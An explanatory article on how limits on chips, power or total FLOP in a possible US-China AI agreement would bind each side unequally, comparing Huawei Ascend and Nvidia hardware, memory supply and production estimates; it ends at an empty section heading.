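# Unequal chip efficiency and the fairness of compute limits between the United States and China

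## Compute limits and the difference between American and Chinese chips

A compute limit is an amount of computing above which an artificial intelligence (AI) project faces a duty, a ban or a threatened response. The limit can be measured in chips, electric power, computing speed or total arithmetic operations. Governments have put such limits into domestic law, and several proposals for an international agreement on AI would make them ceilings for both the United States and China.

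American developers can buy the best chips from Nvidia and other American designers. US export controls push Chinese developers toward domestic chips, such as Huawei's Ascend series, and they need more of these chips and more electricity to do the same computation. The same numerical limit in an agreement can therefore allow the two countries different amounts of computing, and the size of the difference depends on which quantity is limited.

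### Why computation serves as the yardstick

Developers train a modern AI model by having chips perform an enormous number of multiplications and additions, which adjust the model's internal numbers (its parameters) until its output fits the training data. "Compute" means both this arithmetic and the hardware that performs it. The arithmetic is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication in the number format that computers use for fractions. A training run's size is its total FLOP, and a chip's speed is the FLOP it performs per second (FLOP/s). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) compares the total to the distance a car has travelled and the chip's performance to the car's speed. Just as a slow car can cover a long distance given enough time, slow chips can complete a large training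 run.

The chips discussed here are accelerators, which are built for AI work, and a cluster is a group of them networked to work on one task. Models trained with more computation tend to perform better, which researchers describe with "scaling laws". According to Pistillo and colleagues, the computation used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. Regulators also like computation as a measure because developers can estimate it before training, outsiders can check it afterwards, and the largest runs cost so much that a threshold doesn't affect universities and small firms.

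The same properties make a large cluster a warning sign to a rival government, which cannot easily inspect a foreign laboratory's unreleased model but can photograph its data center. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites reliably reveal data centers above about 10 megawatts (MW) if nobody tries to hide them. A government that expects the finished model to bring a decisive military or cyber advantage may think it has to act before the model is finished. The US government already treats Chinese computing as a security matter. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, attached conditions to chip sales to China in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). One stated aim was to keep China's advanced computing from exceeding America's in a way that harms US national security. Some strategists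 propose that states deter one another's AI projects by threatening to sabotage them.

A big cluster is weak evidence of any particular intention. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling. The cluster may also be used to answer users' questions. Training compute has also become a less reliable measure of a model's ability. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, explain that better algorithms get more out of the same computation, and that some models gain ability by computing longer when they answer, which the training total does not include. They still consider training compute the best proxy available before deployment. They recommend it for identifying the ten or twenty most advanced models, but advise against using it to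 track a fixed level of capability over the years. Such a loose proxy is tolerable when exceeding the limit leads to an audit, but much less so when it leads to a ban or an attack.

### Two formulas

The size of a training run is a product of four terms:

**training FLOP = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilization × time**

Peak speed is the theoretical maximum in the manufacturer's data sheet. Utilization is the share of peak speed that the run achieves, typically between 20% and 60% for language models, according to Erben and colleagues. It is below 100% because chips sit idle while data travels to and from memory, and some calculations cannot start until others finish.

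Ten thousand Nvidia H100s, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s, would perform about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilization. At 20% utilization, they would need 180 days to do the same computation.

A second formula gives the electric power of the site:

**site power = number of chips × power per chip × overhead**

The overhead is a multiplier for cooling, networking and the building's other power needs. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 MW, or roughly one kilowatt per chip including overhead.

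Both formulas include the number of chips, so we can eliminate it and calculate a site's computing speed from its power supply. The speed equals the site power divided by the overhead, times the chip's efficiency in FLOP/s per watt. With the same power and overhead, a site whose chips are half as efficient computes half as fast.

A limit on any one of these quantities leaves others unrestricted. The table compares two imaginary chips with a standard one. The "slow" chip has half the standard speed and draws half the power. The "hungry" chip has the standard speed but draws twice the power. Overhead, utilization and time are the same for all three.

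| The limit counts | Left free | Computation allowed with slow chips | Computation allowed with hungry chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Peak speed, power, utilization, time | Half | The same |
| Site power | Efficiency, utilization, time | The same | Half |
| FLOP/s | Power, utilization, time | The same, from twice as many chips | The same, at twice the power |
| Total FLOP per run | Number of chips, power, number of runs | The same, with twice the chips or twice the time | The same, at twice the electricity |

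Under an equal limit on the number of chips, a country with slower chips can do less computation. An equal limit on power has the same effect on a country with less energy-efficient chips. Limits on FLOP/s or total FLOP allow both countries the same amount of computation, but a country whose chips are slower and less efficient has to buy more chips and pay for more power to reach the limit.

Total FLOP is also neutral between chips in the sense that, for many large language models, it can be estimated without reference to hardware. It is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Erben and colleagues tested this approximation on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,384 H100s. The formula gave 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and a more detailed calculation gave 4.06 × 10^25.

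A country with plentiful chips keeps some advantages under a seemingly neutral limit on the size of each training run. The limit does not restrict how many runs a country performs, the experiments that precede them, or the computation used to serve users. Pistillo and colleagues note that for widely used systems, serving users can take several orders of magnitude more computation than training.

### Number formats, memory and common units

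A chip's peak speed depends on how precisely it represents the numbers it multiplies. A 16-bit format can distinguish at most 65,536 values, an 8-bit format 256 and a 4-bit format 16. Less precise numbers require less circuitry and less data transfer to and from memory, and each halving of the bit length typically doubles the operations per second on the same hardware. An H100, for example, performs about twice as many operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit.

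Lower precision increases rounding error, which can make training unstable. Erben and colleagues described 16-bit as the standard for training in 2025, at least among developers who publish their methods, and 8-bit as promising. Developers have mainly used 4-bit formats to run finished models cheaply.

Differences in the number formats that chips support complicate any comparison between countries. Suppose two chips have equal 16-bit speeds but only one has a fast 8-bit mode. Under a limit on chips or power, the developer with the 8-bit mode can perform up to twice as many operations. Under a limit on total FLOP, that developer only reaches the limit sooner, provided that every operation counts the same. A limit on FLOP/s has to specify the format, or the parties' interpretations of it will differ by a factor of two.

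One of two composite units, the H100-equivalent, expresses computing speed as a number of H100s, each at 989 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. Two chips of half that speed make one H100-equivalent. A limit in H100-equivalents is therefore a limit on speed, and it belongs with FLOP/s in the table. The unit does not measure power use. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 10 MW for 10,000 H100-equivalents is based on the H100's efficiency. Chips half as efficient would draw about 20 MW to reach the same speed and would be easier to spot.

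US export rules measure a single chip's total processing performance (TPP), which is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. At 16 bits, the H100's TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Its 8-bit TPP is the same because the speed doubles while the bit length halves, so a designer cannot raise the score just by quoting a coarser format. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule of January 2026 opened case-by-case review of sales to China for chips with a TPP below 21,000, a threshold about a third above the H100's score.

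The same rule also caps memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between processor and memory, at 6,500 gigabytes per second. Neither TPP nor the H100-equivalent includes memory bandwidth, but slow memory leaves a processor idle while it waits for data, which lowers utilization in the training formula. Advanced accelerators therefore carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. Two clusters with the same number of H100-equivalents can differ a good deal in how much training they do if one has slower memory.

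Export controls limit China's access to each of these ingredients. The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China, and according to Ansari, the controls also cover chipmaking equipment, notably the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, produce HBM, which the controls have made scarce in China, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors. Chinese designers without access to these suppliers use older processes, whose larger transistors use more energy per operation. They can recover speed by networking more chips together, but this doesn't reduce the energy used per operation.

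### Thresholds already in law

Existing law mostly sets compute thresholds in total FLOP. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. In the worked example above, the 10,000 H100s would pass that threshold after 29 days.

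The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give both the hardware formula and the formula based on parameters and tokens for calculating compute. They accept estimates within 30% and count every operation equally, whatever its precision. Providers must include the computation used to generate private synthetic training data, but they may leave out exploratory research that only teaches their staff how to train more efficiently. A laboratory with many chips can therefore do a great deal of this research before its main training run without having to count the computation.

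The United States set higher thresholds in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Its reporting requirements applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and to clusters with a speed above 10^20 operations per second and networking above 100 gigabits per second. A cluster with a speed of 10^20 operations per second, running at 40% utilization, would complete 10^26 operations in about a month. It would contain about 101,000 H100s if measured by their 16-bit speed, or half as many if measured by their 8-bit speed.

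A developer that crosses any of these thresholds must report or take precautions, but can continue the project. The international proposals are stricter. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight of them and found four that give specific figures. The outright ceilings on a training run vary a thousandfold, from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Two of the four also cap a cluster's speed, at 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP/s.

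### When a limit binds, and what would make it fair

A limit *binds* a party if the party could and would otherwise exceed it. A ceiling of 100,000 chips does not bind a country that can obtain only 50,000 in the next few years. A power limit also does not bind a country that runs out of chips before it reaches the limit, however inefficient the chips are.

How much a limit harms a party is a separate question from whether it binds. A party may lose little under a binding limit if it had planned to go only slightly further. But it may lose a good deal under a limit far above anything it plans to build, because it must admit inspectors to its data centers or give up the prospect of catching up later. Getting less computation per chip or watt therefore does not prove that a limit harms a party, since the harm also depends on what the party would have built without the limit.

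Complaints about fairness can rest on three different standards:

- **Equal numbers:** both parties have the same written figure.
- **Equal capability:** the figures leave both parties able to do the same amount of computation.
- **Equal burden:** the parties make comparable sacrifices, judged by what each gives up or pays.

A hypothetical case shows how much the standards can differ. Country A gets 10^18 FLOP/s from each megawatt, and Country B, with less efficient chips, gets half that. A runs 400 MW of AI data centers and B runs 150 MW. They agree that A will cut to 100 MW and now have to set B's limit. For the burden standard, assume the negotiators compare percentage cuts.

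| Standard | A's limit | B's limit | Speed A may keep | Speed B may have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 100 MW | 100 MW | 10^20 FLOP/s | 5 × 10^19 FLOP/s |
| Equal capability | 100 MW | 200 MW | 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^20 FLOP/s |
| Equal burden | 100 MW | 37.5 MW | 10^20 FLOP/s | 1.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s |

B's permitted power in the highest row is more than five times that in the lowest. At 100 MW each, B has half of A's speed, but A has shut down three quarters of its capacity and B only a third. A limit of 200 MW would not constrain B, which has only 150 MW, so B could keep building while A switched machines off. Cutting both by 75% preserves A's original lead of more than five to one, which B's government would find hard to defend at home.

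Equal burden is also the least settled of the three, because percentage cuts are only one way to measure sacrifice. If the parties compared electricity bills instead, B would be the aggrieved party even under equal capability, because it would pay for twice the power to use its full allowance.

Suppose the negotiators limit each country to 10^20 FLOP/s instead of setting the limit in megawatts. Both countries are then allowed the same peak speed, which removes most of the dispute over chip efficiency. The burden is still unequal, because A must still shut down three quarters of its capacity while B, at 7.5 × 10^19 FLOP/s, shuts down nothing. Equal peak speed also makes their capabilities only approximately equal. If both countries reach the limit, but A's software and memory let it train at 60% utilization while B manages 20%, A completes three times as much training in the same time.

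## Huawei's and Nvidia's machines under the same limit

Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, is slower than Nvidia's chips of that year and uses more energy per operation. Huawei makes up for the low speed by linking many chips together. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 of them across 16 racks and competes with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a single rack of 72 Blackwell-generation chips. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) compared the two machines in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, written for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis. The figures below come from a Tom's Hardware news report on their analysis, *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, except for the power per chip, which is calculated from the others. A petaFLOP/s is 10^15 FLOP/s.

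| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Huawei's figure divided by Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| 16-bit speed per chip | 0.78 petaFLOP/s | 2.5 petaFLOP/s | 0.31 |
| 16-bit speed of the machine | 300 petaFLOP/s | 180 petaFLOP/s | 1.7 |
| Power of the machine | 559 kW | 145 kW | 3.9 |
| Power per chip, with its share of networking | 1.46 kW | 2.01 kW | 0.72 |
| Power per trillion FLOP/s | 1.87 W | 0.81 W | 2.3 |
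| Memory bandwidth of the machine | 1,229 TB/s | 576 TB/s | 2.1 |

Nvidia's Blackwell chip is about 3.2 times as fast as Huawei's Ascend (2.5 / 0.78), and Nvidia's machine does about 2.3 times as much computation per watt (1.87 / 0.81). The gap per watt is smaller because the Ascend uses 72% as much power as the Blackwell.

SemiAnalysis has published three values for the efficiency gap: 2.6 in the subtitle of its article, 2.5 in the text, and 2.3 in the table that Tom's Hardware reproduced. The speeds hardly differ between them, so the disagreement must be about power. CloudMatrix draws 4.1 times as much power as Nvidia's rack in the text and 3.9 times as much in the table. Dividing these figures by the ratio of the speeds gives 2.5 and 2.3. The gap would be 2.6 if Nvidia's rack drew about 129 kW instead of 145 kW, and TweakTown's *AI servers of the future* puts it at 132 kW. SemiAnalysis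 probably used more than one estimate of the machines' power. The difference would matter to negotiators who wanted to offset the inefficiency of Chinese chips with extra megawatts. Against an American limit of 100 MW, China would get 230 MW under the lowest value and 260 MW under the highest.

Huawei chose a design that uses a lot of power partly because China could supply it. Patel and colleagues argue that China is short of silicon but not electricity, because it has added as much generating capacity since 2011 as the entire US grid has.

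### Three limits applied to the two machines

Suppose China could use only CloudMatrix machines and the United States only GB200 racks. The table is calculated from the figures above and gives speeds in exaFLOP/s (10^18 FLOP/s) of 16-bit arithmetic. It leaves out the power for cooling the building. Including that power would reduce both countries' totals under the power limit by the same proportion if cooling added the same percentage to each country's power use.

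| Limit for each country | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips | 7.8 exaFLOP/s, using 15 MW | 25 exaFLOP/s, using 20 MW |
| 100 MW | 54 exaFLOP/s, from 69,000 chips | 124 exaFLOP/s, from 50,000 chips |
| 10^26 FLOP per run, at 40% utilization | 10^26 FLOP, using 129 GWh | 10^26 FLOP, using 56 GWh |

China does worst under the limit on chips. Its 10,000 chips draw a quarter less power than the American ones, but the limit prevents it from using the saving to run more chips. Under the power limit, it can run 19,000 more chips than the United States, which narrows the gap from 3.2 to 2.3.

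Under the limit on total FLOP, the two countries instead differ in how many chips and how much power they need. To finish in 90 days, the Chinese developer needs about 41,000 chips in 107 CloudMatrix machines, drawing 60 MW. The American developer needs about 12,900 chips in 179 racks, drawing 26 MW. If the Ascends achieved lower utilization than the Blackwells, the Chinese developer would need still more of both.

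The extra electricity is a minor expense. Tom's Hardware gives a price of $56 per megawatt-hour in some Chinese regions in 2025. At that price, the additional 73 GWh would cost about $4 million. Lockwood, who maintains a technical reference on the Ascend series, lists the CloudMatrix 384 at $8.2 million, so the 107 machines would cost almost $880 million. A Chinese negotiator who accepted a limit on total FLOP would therefore have little reason to complain about the electricity bill. The burden is finding 41,000 scarce chips for a job that takes the United States fewer than 13,000.

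### How the gap changes with newer chips

The ratios of 3.2 and 2.3 describe machines from a single year. Huawei's chip for 2026 is the Ascend 950, which it sells in two versions with the same processor, the 950PR and the 950DT, which has faster memory. Lockwood puts the best version of the 950DT at 547 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, 30% less than the 910C. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire had already noticed the decline in Huawei's published plans and took it as a sign that Chinese factories were struggling.

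Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI computing, gave a more detailed explanation in its 2026 report on Huawei and Nvidia. TSMC in Taiwan made many of the 910C's processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic), which reached Huawei through an intermediary in breach of the export controls. The 950 depends much more on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, whose process produces more defects. Larger dies are more likely to contain a defect, so Huawei replaced the 910C's two dies of about 665 square millimetres with two of about 400.

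In return, the 950 has fast 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point modes, which the 910C lacks. Its 8-bit speed is about 1 petaFLOP/s, roughly half that of Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Nvidia has advanced much further in the same period. Its B300 performs 13.5 petaFLOP/s in 4-bit arithmetic, almost seven times the Ascend 950's 2 petaFLOP/s. Epoch expects the ratio between the two companies' chips to reach about 17.5 in 2027, which is also the ratio between Nvidia's next chip, Rubin, at 35 petaFLOP/s in 4-bit arithmetic, and the Ascend 950.

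Such ratios depend on which speed the manufacturer quotes. The "dense" speed counts every multiplication, while the "sparse" speed, typically double, assumes the chip can skip some numbers set to zero. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* lists Nvidia's H200 at 4 petaFLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic and concludes that a Huawei chip planned for 2027, at 2 petaFLOP/s, will be half as fast. The 4 appears to be the sparse speed, because Epoch gives the closely related H100 a dense speed of 1.98 petaFLOP/s. On dense figures, the two chips would be about equally fast.

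The gap per watt has also grown, at least according to the manufacturers' ratings. Huawei rates a cabinet of 64 Ascend 950DT chips at about 100 kW and 58.8 petaFLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic. Nvidia rates a rack of its Vera Rubin generation at a maximum of 227 kW. Tom's Hardware reports an 8-bit speed of 17.5 petaFLOP/s for each Rubin chip, so the rack's 72 chips would reach 1,260 petaFLOP/s. Huawei's cabinet needs 1.7 W per trillion FLOP/s, more than nine times the 0.18 W that Nvidia's rack needs.

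In 16-bit arithmetic, Huawei's new cabinet looks less efficient than CloudMatrix, at 3.2 W per trillion FLOP/s against 1.87 W. This comparison is less reliable, because it compares Huawei's rounded rating with an outside estimate. Huawei's hardware also looks less efficient than Nvidia's when single components are compared. Lockwood lists a plug-in card with an Ascend 950PR at under 600 W and 425 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, or up to 1.4 W per trillion. The H100, which TechInsights' *It's Getting Hot In Here* puts at 700 W, needs about 0.7 W per trillion. On these ratings, Huawei's 2026 card may use up to twice as much energy per operation as a chip that Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

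None of these ratings measures actual power use. NVIDIA says its figure is for planning power and cooling, not for predicting what a rack will draw. The company also sells software that shifts unused power between racks, and says that with suitable cooling an operator can install up to 40% more chips without increasing the site's power supply. The gain is smaller for training, which keeps chips busier than serving users does. An operator under a power limit can therefore add chips without buying more efficient ones, although the chips will not always run at full speed.

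According to Epoch, Nvidia says Rubin delivers 5.4 times Blackwell's performance per megawatt. This claim also deserves some caution, because the ratings support a smaller gain in raw arithmetic. If the GB200's speed doubles with each halving of the bit length, its rack needs about 0.20 W per trillion FLOP/s in 4-bit arithmetic and Rubin's needs about 0.09 W, a 2.2-fold improvement. The rest of the claimed gain would have to come from factors other than peak speed, such as memory and software.

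The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a data center in Inner Mongolia. At Huawei's ratings, that many chips would fill 2,500 cabinets, draw 250 MW and perform 147 exaFLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic. About 8,400 Nvidia Rubins could match that speed in 117 racks drawing 27 MW. A limit of 100,000 chips per site would therefore forbid DeepSeek's data center but permit an American one, filled with Rubins, that is almost twelve times as fast.

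### The memory bottleneck

Huawei cannot get enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for the processors it has, so better processors alone would not solve its problem. Each Ascend 910C needs eight stacks of HBM. According to Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Samsung alone shipped 7 million stacks to China between 2 December 2024, when the United States announced controls on HBM, and the end of that month, when it required full compliance. Altogether China acquired about 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million chips.

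The same analysts forecast that CXMT, China's main memory manufacturer, would make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. They thought Huawei could have built more than 5 million with unlimited memory. By their estimates, the memory shortage alone reduces Huawei's possible output by a factor of about seventeen.

Huawei designed its chips around the shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). When a language model processes a user's prompt, the chip does a lot of arithmetic for each byte it fetches from memory. When the model generates its answer, the chip has to fetch the model's parameters repeatedly and does comparatively little arithmetic each time. Slow memory therefore limits prompt processing much less than answer generation. Huawei intended the 950PR mainly for processing prompts and gave it a more plentiful kind of memory with a bandwidth of 1.6 TB/s.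 It kept the scarce HBM for the 950DT, which has a bandwidth of 4 TB/s and can also train models.

Epoch estimates Huawei's production for 2026 as follows:

| Chip | Source of the memory | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

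The total of 1.5 million is several times what Patel and colleagues thought domestic memory would permit. Half of it is chips with the slower memory, which they had dismissed as unsuitable for leading models. But their forecast for Chinese HBM was close to Epoch's later estimate.

To compare the companies, Epoch converts their chips into H100-equivalents. A 910C counts as about 0.8 and a 950 as about 0.5, so Huawei's 1.5 million chips come to 880,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips come to 23 million. Nvidia makes about four times as many chips, and they are almost seven times as fast on average, so Huawei's output in H100-equivalents is less than 4% of Nvidia's.

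The outlook for Huawei worsens once the stockpile runs out, which Epoch expects in 2026. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output would stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch calculates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers can provide to Huawei, and 2.7 times as much computing speed per gigabyte, so its total output is about 200 times Huawei's. By 2028 Nvidia's memory advantage falls to 11 times as Chinese factories expand, but its chips have nine times the speed per gigabyte, so its output is still about 100 times Huawei's.

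Huawei compares somewhat better with Nvidia on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic. Again with Chinese HBM alone, its total bandwidth would grow from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028. A limit in H100-equivalents doesn't count memory bandwidth, so a Chinese cluster at the limit could have more of it than an American one. The extra bandwidth would help more with serving users than with training.

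### How far to trust the production estimates

Epoch acknowledges that several of its inputs are guesses. It infers the amount of smuggled memory from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue, assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte, and calls the result highly speculative. It assumes that Huawei receives 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and a smaller share later, as other Chinese chip designers compete for it. It also assumes that CXMT reaches its stated capacity only at the end of each year and that a finished chip takes another five months. These two timing assumptions alone cut the estimate of chips with Chinese HBM to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

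The gap is so wide that such errors hardly change the conclusion for 2026. If Huawei made four times as many chips with Chinese HBM as Epoch thinks, its output would rise to about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, still only 5% of Nvidia's. In Epoch's own extreme case, the share is 6%. McGuire reached similar results in 2025 with a different method. He assumed that Huawei would make 1 million chips in 2026, which put its output at under 3% of Nvidia's. In a deliberately generous scenario, he assumed 2 million chips, which raised the share to about 4%. McGuire wrote to defend the export controls, but his generous scenario gives less reason to suspect that he chose low numbers to suit his argument.

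Forecasts for 2028 are much less certain. Epoch thinks Nvidia's Rubin Ultra might be between one and two times as fast as Rubin, and could have as little as 192 GB of memory, although Nvidia first planned about 1 TB. Epoch also assumes that memory will remain the limit on Huawei's production. If SMIC's processors or chip packaging ran short first, Huawei would produce less than Epoch expects.

Comparing Huawei with Nvidia only roughly compares China with the United States. Nvidia sells worldwide, so its 23 million H100-equivalents will not all go to American data centers, but the United States also has other large suppliers. McGuire estimates that Google's own AI chips added 34% to Nvidia's computing output in 2025, while the Chinese designer Cambricon could add perhaps 12% to Huawei's. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues put the American share of the world's installed AI computing at more than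 70% in September 2025.

Even past production is hard to establish. For 2025, McGuire cites a US government estimate of 200,000 Chinese AI chips, while Patel and colleagues counted 805,000 from Huawei alone. Negotiators who wanted to set limits as a percentage of existing stocks would first have to resolve this fourfold disagreement, presumably through declarations and inspections.

Huawei has at least confirmed that supply is short. Its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said in September 2026 that the company lacked the capacity to meet even Chinese demand, according to Tom's Hardware. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* reports that Huawei raised the price of the 950DT by 60% and blamed tight component supply.

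### Larger linked machines

Huawei is most competitive in connecting chips, which must constantly exchange results when they share the work on one model. In Nvidia's Blackwell rack, each of the 72 chips can send data to the others at 900 GB/s, but data leaving the rack travels at only 100 GB/s per chip. Huawei's CloudMatrix offers only 400 GB/s, but maintains that speed among all 384 of its chips. It uses 6,912 optical transceivers to do this, which convert electrical signals to light and back and add to the machine's power use.

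In 2025 Huawei announced a much larger successor, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, with up to 8,192 chips. Epoch explains that Huawei cannot give every pair of chips in such a machine a full-speed connection, so it arranges them in levels, with 64 chips in a cabinet, 16 cabinets in a group of 1,024 and eight groups in total. Distant chips share links that may become congested, so the software has to keep most traffic between nearby chips. Epoch considers the approach credible but says Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge it.

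Huawei has so far shown a smaller version. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* describes a 1,024-chip machine that Huawei exhibited in July 2026, and Huawei's product page also gives 1,024 as the maximum. At the listed ratings, this machine would perform about 940 petaFLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic and draw 1.6 MW. A single Vera Rubin rack would be a third faster and draw 227 kW.

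The older design is in wider use. Lockwood cites Huawei's claim that it has deployed more than 1,000 of the systems on which CloudMatrix is built. A thousand of these systems, each with the full 384 chips, would amount to about 300,000 H100-equivalents and draw 559 MW.

A treaty that defined a large project by the number of chips in one linked machine would heavily penalize this strategy. It would count CloudMatrix as more than five times the size of Nvidia's Blackwell rack, although CloudMatrix is only 1.7 times as fast.

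### Huawei's own timetable

Epoch wrote its report before Huawei revised its plans in September 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* gave the earlier timetable in 2025, with the Ascend 960 due at the end of 2027. Huawei now promises the 960DT version for the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR version for the third quarter. The table compares the plans with Rubin, which Nvidia intends to release at the end of 2026. Speeds are in petaFLOP/s, and the last two columns are calculated.

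| Huawei chip | Planned release | 8-bit speed | 4-bit speed | Rubin's lead, 8-bit | Rubin's lead, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT | End of 2026 | 1 | 2 | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| Ascend 960DT | Early 2027 | 2 | 4 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| Ascend 960PR | Third quarter of 2027 | 2 | 8 | 8.8 | 4.4 |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 3.6 | 14 | 4.9 | 2.5 |
| Ascend 980 (preliminary) | 2029 | 7.2 | 28 | 2.4 | 1.3 |

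If Huawei keeps to these dates, the gap in early 2027 will be closer to nine than to 17.5. However, Epoch expects Nvidia to follow Rubin with Rubin Ultra and a further generation, Feynman, in 2028. Feynman will probably stack two layers of processor circuits made with TSMC's most advanced process. Huawei also plans to stack circuits, a technique it calls LogicFolding, but not in an Ascend chip before 2030. Epoch concludes that Huawei will trail by three to four years until at least 2030. The new timetable is compatible with that conclusion, since even the Ascend 980, due in 2029, would be slower than the 2026 Rubin.

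The release date also doesn't show how many chips Huawei can make. Huawei could launch the 960DT nine months early and still lack the memory to make many of them, since each one needs 288 GB, twice as much as the largest 950DT. The plans show that chip ratios depend increasingly on the number format. From 2025 to 2026, Huawei lowered the planned 8-bit speed of the Ascend 970 from 4 to 3.6 petaFLOP/s but raised its planned 4-bit speed by 75%, from 8 to 14 petaFLOP/s.

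### A conversion factor over two years

Negotiators might try to correct an equal limit on chips by allowing China more of them. For every 10,000 American chips, they could allow 32,000 Chinese ones based on the CloudMatrix comparison, or 175,000 based on the comparison between the Ascend 950 and Rubin. The table shows the resulting speeds in exaFLOP/s of 8-bit arithmetic if both countries filled their allowances with the newest chips. The figures are calculated from the published plans. For Rubin Ultra, they use Epoch's middle estimate of 38 petaFLOP/s in 4-bit arithmetic and assume half that speed in 8-bit.

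| Chips in use (US / China) | United States, 10,000 chips | China, 32,000 chips | China, 175,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin / Ascend 950DT | 175 | 32 | 175 |
| Rubin / Ascend 960DT | 175 | 64 | 350 |
| Rubin Ultra / Ascend 970 | 190 | 115 | 630 |

The lower factor would have been right for the machines of 2025, but once the United States installed Rubins, it would have more than five times China's speed. The higher factor would give the two countries equal speed at first, but by 2028 China would have more than three times America's speed if Huawei met its targets and could make the chips. Feynman would shift the ratio back towards the United States. Either side could therefore regret a fixed factor within two years, and neither could predict which side would.

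A fixed factor for power would fail in the same way. If China received 230 MW for every 100 MW in the United States, Rubin racks at their ratings would give the United States about 555 exaFLOP/s, and Ascend 950DT cabinets would give China about 135. The United States would still have about four times as much compute, even though the allowance was meant to make the two countries equal.

Real fleets contain several generations of chips, so their average speeds would diverge more slowly than these figures suggest. A limit on the number of chips would still encourage both countries to replace old chips with new ones, which is easier for the country that can buy millions of them a year. Limiting FLOP/s directly would need no conversion factor, as long as the parties agreed to measure dense speeds in the same number format.

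### Whom a high limit binds

A limit on total FLOP needs no conversion factor either, but if it is set high enough, it constrains only the country with more chips. A training run of 10^27 FLOP completed in 90 days at 40% utilization takes about 325,000 H100-equivalents, which is 1.4% of Nvidia's estimated output for 2026 and 37% of Huawei's. China could do this with domestic chips if it devoted more than a third of a year's production to one project. At 10^28 FLOP, the requirement rises to 3.25 million H100-equivalents, about 14% of Nvidia's output and almost four times Huawei's.

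A ceiling of 10^28 FLOP would forbid training runs that American developers could soon carry out but that Chinese developers could hardly attempt with Huawei's chips alone. Even if spread over a whole year, a run of that size would occupy more than 90% of the chips that Huawei makes in 2026. Older stocks, other Chinese chips and imports, including any licensed sales of Nvidia's H200, would make it easier. A ceiling of 10^25 FLOP would restrict developers in both countries, since about 3,250 H100-equivalents can reach it in 90 days.

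The United States also leads when individual sites are compared, though by less than in national totals. The planned data center in Inner Mongolia would need just over a year to perform 10^27 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilization. McGuire describes the largest American data center at the end of 2025, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, as equivalent to about 275,000 H200s, which could perform the same computation in about 106 days.

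China gives up little at first under a high FLOP ceiling because its chips are inferior. An American negotiator could reasonably object that only the United States was making a sacrifice. A Chinese negotiator could reply that the ceiling would constrain China later, just as it was catching up. In Epoch's most optimistic scenario, Huawei produces 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, and a 90-day run of 10^28 FLOP would then need 18% to 27% of that year's output.

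## Training large models on Huawei chips

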